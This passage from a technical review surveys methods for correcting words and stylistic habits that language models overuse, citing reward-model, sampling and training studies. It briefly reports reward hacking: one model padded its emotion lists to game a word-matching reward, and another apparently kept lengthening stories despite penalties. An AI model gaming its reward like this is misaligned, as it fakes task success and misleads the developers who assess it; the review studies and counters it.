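Kulkarni and colleagues tested MaD-RL on mathematics problems with solutions in five languages and on programming problems with solutions in five programming languages. When they rewarded only correct answers, a model that had started with a nearly even mix of languages came to favour Chinese on one set of mathematics problems and Spanish on another. MaD-RL could steer the mix across responses, though accuracy fell somewhat. DeepSeek-AI's language-consistency reward for R1, by contrast, scores each response by itself. MaD-RL allows targets that depend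 on the prompt, but Kulkarni and colleagues used the same target for every prompt in all their experiments.

Before this training, they used SFT to make all the languages reasonably common, because a method that learns from the model's own responses can't reward a category that never appears. Rare words have the same problem. Arabi and colleagues give each response a reward of

2 × (target rate of its outcome − that outcome's share of the other responses)

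Arabi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to sample from distributions described in the prompt. For a coin that should come up heads 0.5% of the time, training lowered the model's probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%, still about eight times the target. They also prove that the size of the reward matters, because training can't hold two rare outcomes at different targets if the reward depends only on whether an outcome is too common or too rare.

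Their reward would fail for a typical overused word in a typical GRPO run. Suppose the word's target rate is 1% and each prompt has 16 responses. If one response contains the word, it gets a reward of 2 × (0.01 − 0) = 0.02, while each of the others gets 2 × (0.99 − 14/15), or about 0.11. The response with the word gets a below-average reward, so training makes the word less likely. If no response contains the word, all rewards are equal and nothing changes. So the word can only become rarer, even if its true rate is already 1%.

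A group would need at least 52 responses before a single use of the word could receive more than the average reward. Even with 64 responses, the formula for the expected update implies that the word would settle at about 0.2% instead of 1%. The penalty λ avoids this problem because it depends on a rate measured across many prompts.

### Retraining the reward model

Penalizing a measured shift in word use compensates for a faulty reward but doesn't fix it. If the fault is in a separate component of the reward, the developer can delete that component, as OpenAI did with the Nerdy reward. More often, a single reward model scores everything, so the developer can't remove only the faulty part.

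In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) instead retrained reward models on counterfactual pairs, in which one response has been rewritten to exaggerate a feature. The five features were length, list formatting, jargon, flattery (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model write 100 pairs that differed mainly in that feature, and collected three human judgements per pair.

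People slightly disliked the features. The average correlation between a feature and their choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model. The reward models and language-model judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models did worse than chance, disagreeing with the majority more than half the time.

The training data offer a partial explanation. When only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. This is another slight preference that a model may have exaggerated, but the jargon in the test pairs was also more blatant than in ordinary responses.

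To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of responses that both lacked a given feature, such as jargon, and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. Training the models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary preference data, reduced their average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

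For the other two features, the correction increased disagreement, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before the correction, the reward models favoured lists about as often as people did and flattery less often, so there was no excess to remove. A developer should therefore check the direction of a bias before correcting it.

The design is also likely to overcorrect, because the added feature is always in the rejected response. To make a reward model indifferent to "nuanced", a developer could add an equal number of pairs in which the chosen response contains the word. Indifference matters because training amplifies a slight dislike as much as a slight preference.

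This kind of overcorrection has already happened with length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. Several penalised length instead, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

### Editing the reward model's internal features

Fein and colleagues propose a correction that needs no retraining. They run the reward model on examples with and without a feature, and average its internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) over each set. The difference between the averages gives a direction p, scaled to length one. They then remove the part of every activation h that lies along this direction:

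h′ = h − (p · h)p

In one test, a reward model chose the best of 64 responses to each prompt. The edit reduced the size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04, averaged over five reward models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The edit also reduced a bias against answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure".

The edit did not work for flattery, because it removed helpful agreement with users along with the harmful kind. Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depended on how closely a text resembled the output of particular language models. The correlation was about 0.1 on average, but 0.2 to 0.4 in magnitude for some models. They consider this bias too entangled with content for such a simple edit to correct. The edit may therefore also struggle with overused words, since they are part of a model's style.

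*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more selective edit with sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature responds to the asterisks that mark bold type. Sun and colleagues compared 500 responses with plain-text copies, found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to formatting, and set them to zero.

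RM-Bench tests whether reward models choose a correct answer over an incorrect one. The edit raised average accuracy across six reward models by 7.3 percentage points in the Hard part, where the incorrect answer has the better formatting. It lowered accuracy by 5.1 points in the Easy part, where the correct answer has the better formatting. Some of that loss is harmless, since formatting had been helping the reward models choose correctly for the wrong reason. When both answers had the same formatting, accuracy fell by 1.0 point.

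Choosing the right features to remove matters a lot. The table shows the Tülu 3 reward model's accuracy after removing features found in that model, and after removing features found in another model.

| Tülu 3 reward model | Easy | Same formatting | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% | 66.5% |
| Its own features removed | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% | 68.1% |
| Another model's features removed | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% | 60.0% |

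The reward model in the last row has by far the highest Hard score, but its bias has reversed. It now does better when the incorrect answer has the better formatting, and its overall accuracy is lower.

Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain text at several layers, using a fixed amount whether or not a text had any formatting. This reduced average accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%, close to guessing. Fein and colleagues may have succeeded with a single direction because they worked only on the final layer and removed only as much of the feature as was present.

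Formatting may be an easy case for this approach because the relevant features were mostly in the model's first few layers, which process the surface of the text. In their test closest to word choice, Sun and colleagues added polite phrases to rejected responses. This reduced one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and editing the reward model raised it to 66.0%. Neither study trained a language model with an edited reward model, so it's unknown how much the edits would change its writing.

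### Keeping the feature out of the reward model's input

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents CARD, a method intended to keep the unwanted feature out of the reward model's input entirely. CARD first trains a network to compress each text into two sets of numbers, one that may depend on the feature and one that must be independent of it. The reward model then receives only the independent set.

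One of their tests resembles the problem of an overused phrase. They added "Yes, you are right." to many of the preferred responses in the training data, which linked the phrase to correct answers. They then tested the reward models on data where this link was weaker or reversed. In the worst case, an ordinary reward model chose correctly 47% of the time and CARD 63%. In a second test, the training data linked positive shoe reviews with colour and negative ones with size. In the worst case, the ordinary model chose correctly 31% of the time and CARD 60%.

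CARD relied much less on the planted patterns, but 60% is a poor score for deciding whether a shoe review is positive. The experiments used small, old language models, which may partly explain the low score.

The basic version also requires the developer to name the unwanted feature in advance. Ng and colleagues prove that the method can in principle work without this requirement if raters differ enough, but this assumes that no irrelevant preference is shared by all of them. If every rater slightly liked the word "underscore", the method would treat its use as part of what makes a response good.

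### What replaces a penalised word

Penalising a word doesn't remove the reason the reward model scored it highly. Suppose that at some point in a text the reference model gives "explore" a probability of 98%, and "delve" and "unpack" 1% each. If both rarer words earn a bonus of 0.096, each rises to 6.1% at β = 0.05. A penalty that holds "delve" at 1% leaves "unpack" at 6.4%. Little of that rise is due to the penalty, since "unpack" would have reached 6.1% without it, but an audit that counted only "delve" would make the correction look completely successful.

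Correcting one pattern can also make another worse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* measured how often models began their stories with the same four words. In one condition, an instruction to avoid clichés raised the share of stories with the most common opening from 32.5% to 53.8%. This correction was a prompt, so the result doesn't show that a penalty in the reward would do the same, but it does show why developers should measure other patterns besides the words they target.

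An obvious response is to add new penalties as new habits appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) does this during training and lists its penalties for creative writing in the order they were introduced. One applies to stories of well over 2,000 words with extra scenes and epilogues. A later one applies to stories of more than 2,500 words with repeated epilogues, and another to sentimental endings that restate the theme. The earlier length penalty evidently didn't end the padding, but the list alone isn't enough to tell whether the model was adapting to it.

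A model can also learn to exploit how a program counts words. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a recording, with a reward based on how many of its words matched the correct ones. The reward did not penalize synonyms, so the model listed more and more emotion words to increase the chance of a match. The researchers had to add a penalty for long lists.

Counting a single word is harder to exploit, but if the penalty depends on uses per thousand words, a model can still reduce it by writing more. Penalizing each use instead avoids that incentive. A program that matches only one exact spelling would also miss other forms of the same word.

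Fixed lists of words also go out of date. *SlopBench* (2026) scores models on 16 well-known chatbot habits, such as using "delve" and offering to "circle back". On six of these, including three of the best-known, the median model was no worse than human writers in any type of text where the habit was scored. A reward that penalised only the items on such a list could target many habits that had already disappeared and miss the ones that replaced them.

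### How close published systems come

Feeding measured shifts back into the reward would mean counting how often every word appears in a model's output, comparing the counts with a baseline, adjusting the reward for each word based on the differences, training with the new reward, and counting again. Each of the published systems does part of this.

Antislop, by Paech and colleagues, comes closest in how it measures overused words and phrases, but it uses the results to build a ban list and fine-tune the model, not to change a reward. It can repeat the measurement, but the published settings ban up to 500 two-word and 500 three-word phrases after the first round and add no more of either in later rounds.

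The system with evolving penalties comes closest to feeding measured shifts back into the reward, since it revises the reward in response to the model's own writing. However, its penalties are descriptions of faults and aren't calculated from word frequencies. *DEFT* (2026) computes a reward from differences in token probabilities, but uses it to encourage shifts rather than correct them. It rewards a model for raising the probability of tokens associated with preferred responses, which could make the model use an overused word even more if raters or their data happened to favour it.

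Companies may have built a complete loop without publishing it. A public test would be fairly simple with an open model. Researchers could start two training runs from the same SFT checkpoint, with the same reward model and prompts. In one run, they would add adjustable penalties for about 50 overused words to the reward. They would also need to count every other word, and ask readers to compare responses from the two runs without knowing which run produced them.

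## What can be corrected without changing the reward?

Developers and users can reduce the use of an overused word or phrase at several points without changing the reward that favoured it. The table starts with the remedies that are easiest to reverse.

| Where the remedy acts | Example | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A line in the prompt against the phrase | The habit, wherever the line is missing |
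| Sampling | Software that blocks the phrase as the model writes | The model's preference for the phrase |
| Weights | Further training against the phrase | The reward, which could restore the habit in a later run |
| Training data | Removing or rewriting examples with the phrase | The reward and any other source of the habit |
| Pretraining objective | A term that discourages confident predictions | Everything that later training adds |

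### Instructions

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to stop using the overused language, as OpenAI did with goblins in Codex. Users can do the same. According to Vesti.bg's *Малката фраза, която издава ИИ и която хората вече копират*, a Bulgarian account of an article in The Atlantic, an OpenAI product manager acknowledged that ChatGPT overuses "not X, but Y" and suggested that users try custom instructions while the company works on the problem.

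*Artificial Epanorthosis*, a July 2026 preprint by Federico Boggia, tested such an instruction. Epanorthosis is a figure of speech in which one corrects what one has just said, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Boggia first measured how often three sizes of Claude used the figure in English, compared with human texts of the same genre.

| Genre | Human, per 10,000 words | Claude, per 10,000 words | p-value |
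|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 0.03 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 0.28 |
| Argument | 17.2 | 22.0 | 0.37 |
| Encyclopedia | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.05 |

The models overused the figure in speeches and underused it in informal answers, but neither difference is statistically significant after correcting for the seven tests. The human speeches are also old and include some by Lincoln and Jefferson, so changes in oratory could explain part of the gap.

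The search patterns may distort the comparison even more. In a check on Italian text, 82% of the matches in model writing were genuine corrections, compared with 17% in human writing, where most were ordinary contrasts. If the English patterns err in the same way, the models made about 27 genuine corrections per 10,000 words in speeches, and people made 2.5. In informal answers, the models would have made 1.1 and people 1.4, so the models' underuse would almost disappear. These estimates leave out the corrections that the patterns miss, about half of the total in the Italian check. The distinction is hard even for people to make. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, notes that the two annotators, one of them Boggia, reached only fair agreement before they settled their differences.

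For the instruction test, the same three models wrote 72 Italian texts, half of them from prompts with an added line asking for affirmative phrasing. The line reduced the figure by 72% in speeches and 70% in arguments. The figure also fell by 48% in promotional text, but that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

With the instruction, the three models averaged 10.9 uses per 10,000 words in speeches and 17.2 in arguments, close to the human rates of about 14 and 12. But the two larger models stopped using the figure altogether, while the smallest only halved its use. If all three wrote similar amounts, the smallest still used it about 33 times per 10,000 words in speeches, more than twice the human rate.

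Telling a model to avoid a phrase can also make it more likely to use that phrase, because the instruction puts the phrase in the text that the model reads. Paech and colleagues give this as one reason to block phrases with software instead.

### Sampling

The simplest way to block a word is to set the probability of its first token to zero, but this also blocks every other word that starts with that token. If the tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", blocking "catatonic" also blocks "cat". When Paech and colleagues banned 8,000 words and phrases in this way, gemma-3-12b's writing score fell from 67.8 to 28 out of 100.

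Their Antislop sampler avoids the problem by waiting until the whole phrase has appeared:

1. The model writes as usual, and the sampler stores the probabilities at each position.
2. The sampler checks the text for complete banned words, phrases and sentence patterns.
3. When it finds one, it deletes the text back to the first token of the phrase.
4. It multiplies that token's probability, at that position only, by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1.
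5. It draws again, leaving out any token whose probability is too small a fraction of the top token's.
6. If the same token comes up again, the sampler accepts it and ignores the phrase at that position, which prevents an endless loop.

Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the list with s = 0.2. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99, and the next candidate, "Mural", has 0.0005. The sampler multiplies 0.99 by 10⁻² to get 0.0099. The probability of "Mural" is about 5% of that, below a cutoff of 10%, so the sampler keeps "Tapestry". In a story with several good alternatives, the same reduction would usually remove the word. At s = 0.4 the factor is 10⁻⁴, and the sampler would usually choose "Mural" or something equally unsuitable instead, while at s = 1 the word is practically banned.

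In tests at s = 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the listed phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt required them. At full strength it removed all of them, and the writing score rose slightly. It also eliminated "not X, but Y" from the output of a small Qwen model.

The main drawback is slower generation, because the model has to rewrite everything after each deleted phrase. With 1,000 banned items, throughput, the amount of text produced per second, fell by 69%, so the same text needs about three times as much computing time. With 8,000 items, throughput fell by 96%, so the text needs about 25 times as much. Paech and colleagues call these worst cases, because few people need such long lists and the team's software checks text in chunks after generating it.

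Steering the probabilities towards a different style seems less effective. *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) describes adding scores from a small model, trained on text in the desired style, to a language model's logits. Weak steering improved the style slightly on some collections of text. The writing stopped being fluent above a strength of about 0.6.

Another approach is to correct the response after the model has written it. Boggia generated six responses to each of a set of Italian prompts and kept the one with the fewest emphatic corrections, which reduced their rate from 59.9 to 20.9 per 10,000 words. Asking the model to rewrite its draft reduced the rate to zero, well below the rate in human writing. These methods work with any chatbot, but it has to write more than one response to each prompt.

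Developers with access to both the base model and the tuned model can also switch between them while generating text, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) do in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*. In their best version, the tuned model generates punctuation and formatting. For other tokens, the base model is used whenever its most likely token has a probability below a set threshold.

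Four expert annotators rated the mixed output 4.04 out of 5 for quality on one set of prompts, compared with 2.83 for the tuned model, and 3.83 on another set, compared with 3.44. They found the mixed responses more varied in 79% of comparisons on the first set and 64% on the second. Mixing two tuned models gave little benefit, so the variety seems to come from the base model.

These results concern variety among responses to the same prompt, and mixing the models does not necessarily make an overused word less common. In the earlier example, the base model gives "explore" a probability of 60% and "delve" 10%, while the tuned model gives "delve" 50%. With γ = 0.7, the word is sampled from the base model, so "delve" appears 10% of the time, but with γ = 0.2, which Wang and colleagues used in one test, it is sampled from the tuned model and "delve" stays at 50%. A higher threshold also brings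 back more of the base model's faults, and some responses stopped too early.

### Weights

Further training can make a correction permanent, so that the model writes at normal speed. Paech and colleagues' method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), learns from the places where the Antislop sampler had to go back. Each example is a triple:

- **The text so far:** a request for a story and the opening "Once upon a time, Princess".
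- **The rejected token:** "Elara".
- **The chosen tokens:** alternatives that would fit, such as "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

For each chosen token c and the rejected token r, the method calculates the difference between their logits, Δ = y(c) − y(r). The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

ln(1 + e^(m − Δ))

Here m is the desired margin. The method weights this loss by (m − Δ)/m, clipped to between 0 and 1, and averages over the chosen tokens. A chosen token's weight is 1 when it is no more probable than the rejected token, and falls to 0 as its lead grows to m. With the default m = 2, training stops raising a chosen token's probability once the token is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the rejected token.

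This can still require a big change. If "Elara" has a probability of 90% and "Nadia" 1%, Δ starts at about −4.5 and has to rise by 6.5. Two further penalties limit unwanted changes. The first lets the chosen and rejected logits move freely within a small window around their original values, and beyond it grows with the square of the distance. The second applies to any movement of the other logits and is also squared. Both apply to logits because lowering the probability of "Elara" raises every other token's probability, and a penalty on probabilities would push unrelated logits to compensate.

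The limits on training help preserve writing quality. In one set of runs, the default settings suppressed 84.5% of the banned phrases and left the writing score at 67.9. Effectively removing the stop at the margin raised suppression to 98.2%, but the score fell to 19.6 and the output broke down into repeated single words. Removing the restraint on the chosen and rejected logits lowered the score to 39.7.

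The next table compares FTPO with DPO on gemma-3-12b. Both methods trained the model on the same positions in the text, but DPO used only one alternative at each position.

| Training | Banned items | Suppression | Writing score | Long-story score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 |
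| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 |

FTPO suppressed 83% to 92% of the phrases and lowered the writing score by at most 1%. DPO suppressed 80% to 82%. Paech and colleagues report that it lost 6 to 15 points in quality, although the scores in their table imply 4.8 to 13.2. With a stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model (β = 1), DPO lost less than 1% in quality and suppressed 74.7% of a 1,000-item list, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. FTPO worked less well on Llama 3.3 70B. Because that model was prone to repetition after this kind of training, the researchers changed only its output layer, and suppression reached 66%.

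Language models gave all the quality scores, with GPT-5 judging the shorter texts and Claude Sonnet 4 the long stories. These models may share the habits that the training removes, so they could mark down a story for lacking a phrase like "a voice barely above a whisper". They might also fail to penalize overuse of the replacement phrases if they use those phrases themselves. The rubric for the shorter texts mostly covers grammar, coherence, formatting and repetition, so it is better for detecting a damaged model than for showing that readers prefer the corrected one. Paech and colleagues call for repeating the evaluation with human judges.

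Some encouraging evidence from human readers comes from a much broader kind of retraining. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, fine-tuning models on an author's books lowered experts' preference for human writing by 44.9 percentage points, to about 38%. One suggested reason is that the models had lost their clichés and ornate language. But they had also learned the author's style, so removing clichés alone might achieve much less. Chakrabarty and colleagues likewise found that trained readers preferred the fine-tuned model's imitation of an author's style 74% of the time.

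Boggia trained small adapters, sets of weights that a developer can attach to a model or remove. DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain sentences raised the rate of emphatic corrections from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words, even though the adapter learned to rank the training pairs correctly. SFT on 797 plain responses reduced the rate from 75.4 to 1.7. The runs also differed in adapter size and amount of data, so they don't isolate the effect of the training method.

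DPO had a similar problem in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), which studied models that write feedback on essays. The human and model-written feedback differed so obviously in style that DPO quickly learned to tell them apart, but the mix of feedback that the model wrote hardly changed. SFT on teachers' comments did change the mix, but it overshot, which shows that imitating human writing can create a new artefact. After training, 41.5% of the model's comments contained a question, compared with 27% of the teachers'.

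One advantage of an adapter is that a developer can adjust its strength. Boggia multiplied the SFT adapter's contribution by a number between 0 and 1. At 0.75, the rate in arguments was 12.3, almost exactly the human rate, but the rate in speeches was zero. At 0.25, the rate in promotional text rose from 68.5 to 96.0. Each setting used only two prompts per genre, with six responses to each, so much of this could be noise. Still, a developer would have to measure the effect in each genre rather than assume it is proportional to the multiplier.

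Another round of reinforcement learning with the same reward can bring back a distortion that was corrected in the weights. For example, a bonus of 0.096 raised one word from 1% to 6.5% of responses at β = 0.05. If FTPO reduces that rate to 0.65% and the developer then trains the corrected model to the optimum again, the rate rises to about 4.3%.

### Training data

Filtering removes examples of a habit before the model can learn from them. This removes the cause if the examples produced the habit, but if the reward produced it, the model can acquire the habit again during reinforcement learning, even after training on clean examples. OpenAI's goblin repairs don't show what filtering does by itself.

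Boggia suggests removing promotional and formulaic examples from SFT data, and Mahapatra considers auditing training collections the most practical near-term remedy, but neither tested the idea.

Deleting whole examples removes much of the dataset when the list of words is long. If a word appears in 6% of SFT examples and the target is 1%, the developer has to delete about 84% of the examples with the word, or 5% of the dataset. For 50 such words that occur independently of one another, deletion would remove over 90% of the data. Rewriting the affected sentences would keep the examples, but if a language model does the rewriting, it may introduce distortions of its own.

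A filter also takes effect only when the developer next trains a model, and by then the list may be out of date. *How to spot AI writing*, an Economist article syndicated in Hindustan Times, describes a study in which chatbots from four companies wrote their own versions of Economist articles and no longer overused "delve". According to Vesti.bg, "not X, but Y" shows no such decline, possibly because a program can easily find "delve" in training data but can't easily separate an empty "not X, but Y" from a useful one.

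### The pretraining objective

Mahapatra tried to prevent overuse at the earliest stage, by changing what the base model learns to optimise. To ordinary next-token prediction, Mahapatra added a reward for entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens:

loss = ordinary prediction loss − λ × entropy

Suppose that one word follows a phrase 90% of the time and another follows it 10% of the time. Without the entropy term, a perfectly trained model learns those probabilities. With λ = 0.1, the optimum is about 88% and 12%. With λ = 1 it is 71% and 29%, and with λ = 5 it is 57% and 43%. The term flattens every prediction, including correct ones, and makes the rarer word more common, which worsens the distortion if the model already overuses that word.

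Mahapatra trained four 410-million-parameter models from scratch and calculated the average ratio for the 24 style features described earlier, with 1 as the target. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

| λ | Average ratio | Distance from 1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
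| 0 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 48.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 53.6 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 1.16 | 239.3 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 786.5 |

Mahapatra concludes that weak regularisation makes the divergence worse and that only strong regularisation works. The first claim rests on λ = 1, which more than tripled the distance from the target. But the weakest setting, λ = 0.1, came closest to the target and barely raised perplexity. Mahapatra prefers λ = 5 because its output contained the most varied word sequences, though no readers judged the output. A model that chose words almost at random would also score well on variety, and the perplexity of 786.5 at λ = 5 suggests that the model had lost much of its ability to predict text.

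The averages are also unreliable. A feature at twice its normal rate and another that never appears average to the ideal ratio of 1. In Mahapatra's main comparison, a model of the same type and size, apparently the publicly released version, had an average ratio of 1.13 without an entropy term. It was both closer to the target and further from Mahapatra's own λ = 0 model than the λ = 5 model was. Four single training runs can't separate the effect of λ from ordinary differences between runs.

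None of the four models went through SFT or preference training afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would persist after those stages. Even if a base model had perfect word frequencies, a reward bonus for "delve" could still make the resulting assistant overuse it.

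## What can be lost by removing a shift?

Removing some shifts can make a model perform worse. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check whether the answers are still correct after a shift is removed.

### Swapping tokens between models

*Sparse but Critical* found that RLVR left most next-token probabilities almost unchanged. To see whether the few large changes mattered, the Qwen Pilot Team had the base model and an RLVR-trained model write solutions together.

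In the forward version, the base model generates the solution, but the trained model supplies the next token wherever the JS divergence between the two models' predictions exceeds a threshold, set between 0.03 and 0.1 for the 32-billion-parameter models. In the reverse version, the trained model generates the solution and the base model supplies the tokens at high-divergence positions. The table gives *Sparse but Critical*'s results on AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token.

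| Training | Tokens inserted | Number per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | trained model's, into base text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | base model's, into trained text | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | trained model's, into base text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | base model's, into trained text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

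Swapping in a few tokens from the other model was enough to give the base model the trained model's gains, or to erase those gains in the trained model. On AIME 2025, 13 tokens from the SimpleRL model raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's own 12.7%. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of allowed swaps increased. Inserting the DAPO model's tokens at random positions instead raised accuracy much more slowly.

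The 38 tokens may not contain everything the training taught. The software ran the trained model at every position to decide where to intervene, so the base model had help choosing the positions as well as the words.

The reverse result is a reason not to move a model's whole distribution back to the base model's. If a developer disliked a model's style and retrained it to match the base model's probabilities, the training would mainly change the few positions where the two models differ, and in these experiments the gains in accuracy came from those positions. The developer could not tell which changes to keep by reading the text, because most of the swapped tokens looked reasonable and many seemed interchangeable.

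However, we can conclude little from the experiments about a word like "delve". They measured correct answers to competition problems after RLVR and didn't involve preference training or essays. They also swapped tokens at all the high-divergence positions, so we can't tell what any single word contributed. Even the twentyfold rise in "delve" described earlier had a JS divergence of only a tenth of the lowest threshold used for these models, so the software would not have swapped the word.

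### Language mixing in reasoning

Language mixing is a more direct test, because developers have removed it through the reward and measured what happened. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek-AI added a language-consistency reward when it trained DeepSeek-R1:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

A 1,000-word chain of reasoning with 50 words in another language scores 0.95 for language consistency. *DeepSeek-R1* adds this score directly to the other rewards. If a correct answer earns one point, a correct solution entirely in the wrong language gets the same total as a wrong solution entirely in the right one. If all 16 solutions to a problem are correct, the language score may be the only difference between their rewards. GRPO divides reward differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a few stray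 words could then decide which solutions it reinforces.

DeepSeek-AI tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. During training, the model's language consistency gradually declined without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics performance about the same but made coding performance slightly worse. DeepSeek-AI accepted this loss because people find the consistent text more readable.

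The loss for the full-size model is harder to determine. DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.8% on CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics competition, compared with 88.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But the score had already dropped to 58.0% in the first intermediate version, which DeepSeek-AI attributes to the small set of examples used to start the training. On AIME 2024, the final model scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

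*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) names two later reasoning systems from other developers, Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1, that also use a language-consistency reward to suppress language mixing.

### What happens when a model must use one language

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tested QwQ-32B-Preview without retraining it. The model switched language in 77.4% of its solutions to Chinese versions of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500. When the researchers blocked all English word tokens so that it had to reason in Chinese, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.0017), or about 28 problems.

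Many language switches were obviously useful. For example, the model wrote "undefined" in English, which is one token, whereas either Chinese equivalent takes two and is more ambiguous. It also used English names for theorems. Some switches were less useful. When the model got stuck, it sometimes changed language entirely and often still failed to solve the problem.

The same restriction raised accuracy on Gaokao Cloze, a set of questions from China's college entrance examination. Li and colleagues suggest that the model reasons better in Chinese on these questions, because its training text probably contained them mostly in Chinese, but switched to English out of habit. A developer who tested only one of the two sets would have been wrong about the restriction's effect on the other.

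Li and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking tokens may itself lower accuracy. A model that is about to write "Cauchy" and can't may continue badly for reasons unrelated to the value of mixing languages. Blocking an equally common set of Chinese tokens would have helped separate the two effects.

They compared complete solutions with and without a switch at a given position to find out which switches helped. They then trained a small classifier to predict a switch's effect from the model's internal activations. Using the classifier to block harmful switches and force helpful ones raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on Gaokao Cloze. The gains varied a lot across the five test splits, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points. If the gains hold up, a penalty on every switch would remove helpful switches along with harmful ones.

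RLVR may have encouraged the mixing. A small model's training checkpoints mixed languages more as RLVR went on, and among responses to the same problem, mixed ones scored better than those in one language. GRPO would therefore reinforce mixing without any direct reward for it. The evidence from finished models is less clear. DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched language in 10.9% of solutions to Chinese prompts and DeepSeek-R1 in 27.1%, although the language reward should have made R1 switch less. Li and colleagues think their use of greedy decoding may explain this.

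### Results from 2026

In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in the language of the question. This is stricter than requiring them not to mix languages, because a model that reasons entirely in English about a non-English question would also fail. The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. MMATH and MMLU-ProX are multilingual benchmarks, and the middle column gives the share of reasoning steps in the language of the question.

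| Reward | MMATH accuracy | Steps in the question's language, MMATH | MMLU-ProX mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 40.0% | 7% | 81.2% |
| With a language bonus | 31.8% | 98% | 77.2% |
| With a gradually rising language target | 38.3% | 98% | 79.0% |

The language bonus lowered MMATH scores by 8.2 points, compared with 1.7 for the gradual method. The gradual method begins with SFT on English reasoning in which 30% of the lines are translated. Reinforcement learning then gives a small bonus to correct solutions with at least 10% of their steps in the target language. Whenever 90% of the correct, properly formatted solutions meet this minimum, the software raises it, up to 95%.

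The methods started from different SFT data, which could account for part of the gap. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the gradual target with a bonus proportional to the share of steps in the target language, accuracy was lower throughout training and ended only slightly above that of the ordinary language bonus. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from forcing the change too quickly, and a developer who measured only the abrupt method would have overestimated how much the model depended on English.

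*Think Natively* (2025) found the same conflict between accuracy and language. Removing the language reward from its training method raised accuracy, but the model answered every question in English. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) describes earlier work in which making models reason in the user's language reduced accuracy on difficult reasoning problems but improved it on questions about culture. This also made the reasoning easier for people to audit.

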